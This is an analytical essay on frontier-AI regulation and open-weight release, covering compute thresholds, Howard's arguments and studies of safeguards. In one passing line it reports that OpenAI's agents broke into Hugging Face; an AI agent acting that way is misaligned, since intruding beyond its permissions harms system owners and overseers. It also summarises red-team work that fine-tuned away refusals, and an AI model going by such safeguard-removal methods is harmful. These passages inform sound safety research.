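Since 2023, lawmakers have kept compute thresholds but mostly attached them to disclosure, testing and incident reports.

| Rule | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Duties began in August 2025 |
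| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and, after amendment, $500 million in annual revenue | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| US federal order of June 2026 | Advanced models, with classified benchmarks | Voluntary |

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of the American one.

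The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk using other criteria, such as how many people use it. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

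In the conversation that Anaconda summarised in late 2023, Howard said that a version of the Act then under discussion would require government permission to build a model that could compete with the leading ones. The final Act requires notice and ongoing safety work, but not permission. Developers can still publish the weights of a model above the threshold, so the Act does not impose the general ban on open frontier models that Howard feared. The Act may still discourage publication, because developers have to manage risks from copies they no longer control.

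The Commission has also addressed the fine-tuning problem that Howard raised in California. Under its July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A fine-tune like Dolphin would use far less. The guidelines spare small developers, but they have the same weakness Howard identified in SB 1047's 25% rule.

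California's SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In July 2025 a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill's compute threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to the California Assembly (2025). The figure was $500 million by September, when Newsom signed the bill. Developers above both thresholds have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while those above only the compute threshold have fewer duties, including publishing a transparency report when they launch a new model. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It does not require developers to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights, the requirement Howard most objected to in SB 1047.

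The revenue test also has a gap, because a company with little revenue could train a very large model and still avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

New York's legislature passed a stricter first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It combined a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute with a $100 million cost test, and would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed amendments with legislators that brought it close to SB 53 and replaced the cost test with one based on revenue. California and New York have both moved away from the kind of safety condition on release that Howard opposed, but have kept the compute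 threshold he criticised.

The federal government has moved towards testing what models can do. In June 2026, Trump issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order also created classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to Mullick (2026), in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*. This suggests that the government will choose which models to focus on by their ability rather than their training compute. But it cannot approve or block a launch under the framework, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). When the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president said the administration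 would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go much further than the state laws. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill counts releasing a model as open source as deployment, so it would revive the conflict between compute thresholds and open release that the state laws have largely avoided.

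## Restricting model weights: concentrated power and misuse

Howard accepts that publishing the weights of strong models will help some people who mean harm, but he thinks restriction is more dangerous. In his 2023 essay, he distinguished having a model from using it through a service. A ChatGPT user types a request and gets a filtered answer, while someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for any task, study its internal calculations and use it to help build the next one. He argued that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, people with full access will far outmatch everyone else. A company whose secret model supplied most people's information could shape what they believed. It could also improve its models faster than outsiders could, so its lead would grow.

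A rule against publishing weights would keep full access inside a few companies. Howard expected everyone else who wanted power or money to try to get it. Hundreds of large companies and most governments could afford the roughly $100 million he thought GPT-4 had cost to train. Others would use bribery, blackmail or hacking to copy the weights, or seek powerful jobs at the labs and the government departments overseeing them. Rich organisations and criminals would then have the strongest versions of the technology, and the public would have only the weakest. Howard thought such imbalances had historically ended in violence.

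He also wrote that nobody can stop models from being copied, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a few companies will monopolise them. Both claims can be true only if some people use the leaked copies and others don't, as when a criminal gang will run stolen weights but a hospital won't. Even then, the companies' power becomes less exclusive as stolen copies spread.

Howard's alternative is to give everyone the full model and rely on those who want to protect society far outnumbering those who want to attack it. Experts in computer security and biological weapons could study the best models and share what they learned. He suggested that AI could help find the infrastructure that most needs protection, reasoning that AI cannot exploit a weak point it cannot identify. His example was a benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen. He admitted that securing every such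 machine would be a big job, but thought it would be much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

### The premise that "We have time"

This argument applies only if AI becomes extremely powerful, but it does not depend on when that happens. Howard wrote that if progress stalled first, licensing would be unnecessary and would do some harm to competition, but "we can live with it".

Howard made a separate case for waiting in the same essay. "We have time," he wrote, citing *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and got 0.4%. They gave a 60% chance to inventing suitable algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16% to getting running costs below $25 an hour, and 60% to making cheap, capable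 robots. The other steps included building enough chip factories and avoiding derailment by war or regulation.

This was weak support for "We have time" even in 2023. By transformative AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A model could help someone attack a power grid long before cheap robots could do a plumber's job. They expected "stunning advancements" that would still fall well short of their definition, and acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number.

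Nobody can settle the forecast before 2043, but its estimates for the early steps now look too pessimistic. If the first three steps were certain and the other seven estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 10%. There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. It called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 without meeting anyone's definition of transformative AGI. Howard's reason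 for delay is therefore much weaker, while the condition his argument about power depends on looks more likely to be met.

### Release cannot be undone

Later in 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They agreed that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and thought existing models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they worried that open-source software practices would not suit much stronger models.

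Programmers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, and most users will install the patch. A flaw in a model often takes long research to understand and has no simple fix. The developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. An attacker who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards or train it to do new things. Seger and colleagues therefore expected open release of highly capable models to help both attackers and defenders, but to help attackers more.

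Howard's point that most people mean well does not answer this, because the outcome also depends on how much damage one attacker can do and how long everyone else needs to prevent it. He opposed regulation partly because its effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo". So far, regulation has been easier to undo than the release of weights. Trump revoked Biden's executive order less than 15 months after it was signed, but nobody can recall the LLaMA weights that users posted online in 2023. But Howard was thinking of licences, and companies that profited from licences would fight harder to keep them than anyone fought for the order's reporting duty.

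Seger and colleagues also described options between releasing the full weights and offering only a chat interface. A developer can release a model in stages, or give researchers and auditors deeper access while keeping the weights on its own computers. The group proposed giving more people a say in how companies develop and govern AI.

These measures would let more people use a model, but whoever controlled the service could still cut them off. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, June 2026) gives two recent examples. Anthropic had reduced its most advanced model's capability when customers used it to improve someone else's model, and the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have done this to a model people had already downloaded. To meet Howard's objection, researchers and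 competitors would need access rights that a company could not withdraw at will.

### Judging the marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much harm open models add by comparing them with what people could already do using closed models, web searches and other tools. An assessor describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses.

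They reached opposite conclusions on the two threats they analyzed themselves. Open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But open image models had made fake sexual images of real people much easier to produce. These models had already harmed people, and they ran on ordinary laptops and phones. Whether open release is safe may therefore depend on the threat.

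Kapoor and colleagues partly agree with Howard about concentration of power. When many people can adapt a model, its developer no longer decides alone what it may do, and companies that build applications face more competition. But they think open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing. This matters a great deal for Howard's argument, because a university with a frontier model's weights and 100 chips would still be far behind a company with the same weights and 100,000 chips.

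Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If regulators compare each new model only with the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. They could avoid this by also setting an absolute limit on how much a public model may help someone make a biological weapon, for example.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that Biden's order had requested. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, including by limiting access to some models. Howard wrote in 2023 that society should keep its options open while it learned more about AI. The NTIA's plan does that better than a permanent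 commitment not to regulate release.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Howard argues that a developer can secure the use of a model but not the model itself, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it. Two studies from August 2025 test this claim.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter they then used ModernBERT, a small language model that Howard's lab helped build, to check whether some of the flagged documents were really dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

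The researchers tested the models on biology questions, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, with no visible loss of ability in other subjects. The team then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

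Filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, and none of the defences tested withstood every attack. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Cyberattacks are probably harder to prevent by filtering, because they rely on the programming knowledge that makes a model useful.

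Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had a team test how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars modified it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. They also trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities.

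Even so, the biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of four internal tests and only one point above it on the other. It did about as well as o3 on external tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The cyberattack version also scored below o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified versions of gpt-oss had not reached that level either. Other open models already scored at or near the original gpt-oss on most biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk.

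Howard is right that attackers can train away refusals, as easily as Dolphin's makers changed Qwen 2's political answers, but wrong that nothing about a model's safety can survive release. Knowledge that a model never learned is hard to add later, and a developer can estimate how dangerous a model might become by trying to make it dangerous before publishing it. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and attackers may find better methods later. If a model fails this worst-case test, the developer still has to choose between withholding it and accepting the risk, which is the choice Howard meant to settle with his argument about power.

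### Howard's posts of June 2026

Howard returned to the argument in June 2026, when he attacked Anthropic's restrictions on using its model for AI research. In posts that Willison quoted, he wrote that Anthropic had "chosen the opposite of the safe path". He complained that it was using its own top model for frontier research and that "they'll sabotage others who try". As a result, he wrote, "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases". He suggested that the leading lab give up such research if people want a slowdown, but he would rather open it up to everyone.

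In 2023 Howard predicted that companies with full access to the best models would use them to build better ones faster than anyone else. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up this work considerably. But sharing the best models would not put everyone on equal terms, because the companies with the most chips could still run the most experiments. It would also speed up AI research everywhere, while his safety plan depends on people having time to find and protect vulnerable infrastructure. Howard's posts do not address this problem.

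### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

A month later, the US government was considering restrictions on open models from China. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered a trade blacklist for several Chinese AI labs, which would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE. More recently, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions.

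These models had come close to the best American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average. Mozilla's own calculation, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, gives 4.4 months. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months. Both newer estimates compare models that the public can use, so they could miss a larger lead inside the labs. For instance, OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

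A four-month gap is far from the lasting monopoly Howard feared, but keeping it that short depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If those companies stopped publishing, the gap could widen without any new law in the West. While they keep publishing, American labs that held back a dangerous ability on their own might delay its spread by only a few months.

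On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other organisations defended open models in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The version on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, while PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined a few days late. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of published weights. But they argued, much as Howard had, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories also had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. Answer.AI is not among the 25, and Howard has made no known public statement on the letter.

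Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never called for a ban. He wrote that a ban would not stop misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He also wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale.

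Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. More scientists with better models could speed up vaccine research, but they could not quickly manufacture and deliver billions of doses. This is a serious objection to Howard's plan, which relies on published weights to help society build its defences.

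Anthropic did not explain what should happen to a model that failed the tests. If failure blocked publication, the rule would resemble the safety condition in SB 1047 and put open developers at the same disadvantage. If the tests only informed the public, open developers would remain free to publish their models, even those that had failed. Masnick was unconvinced by Amodei's assurances and accused Anthropic in his headline of wanting "To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Mozilla, which had signed the letter, said that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.
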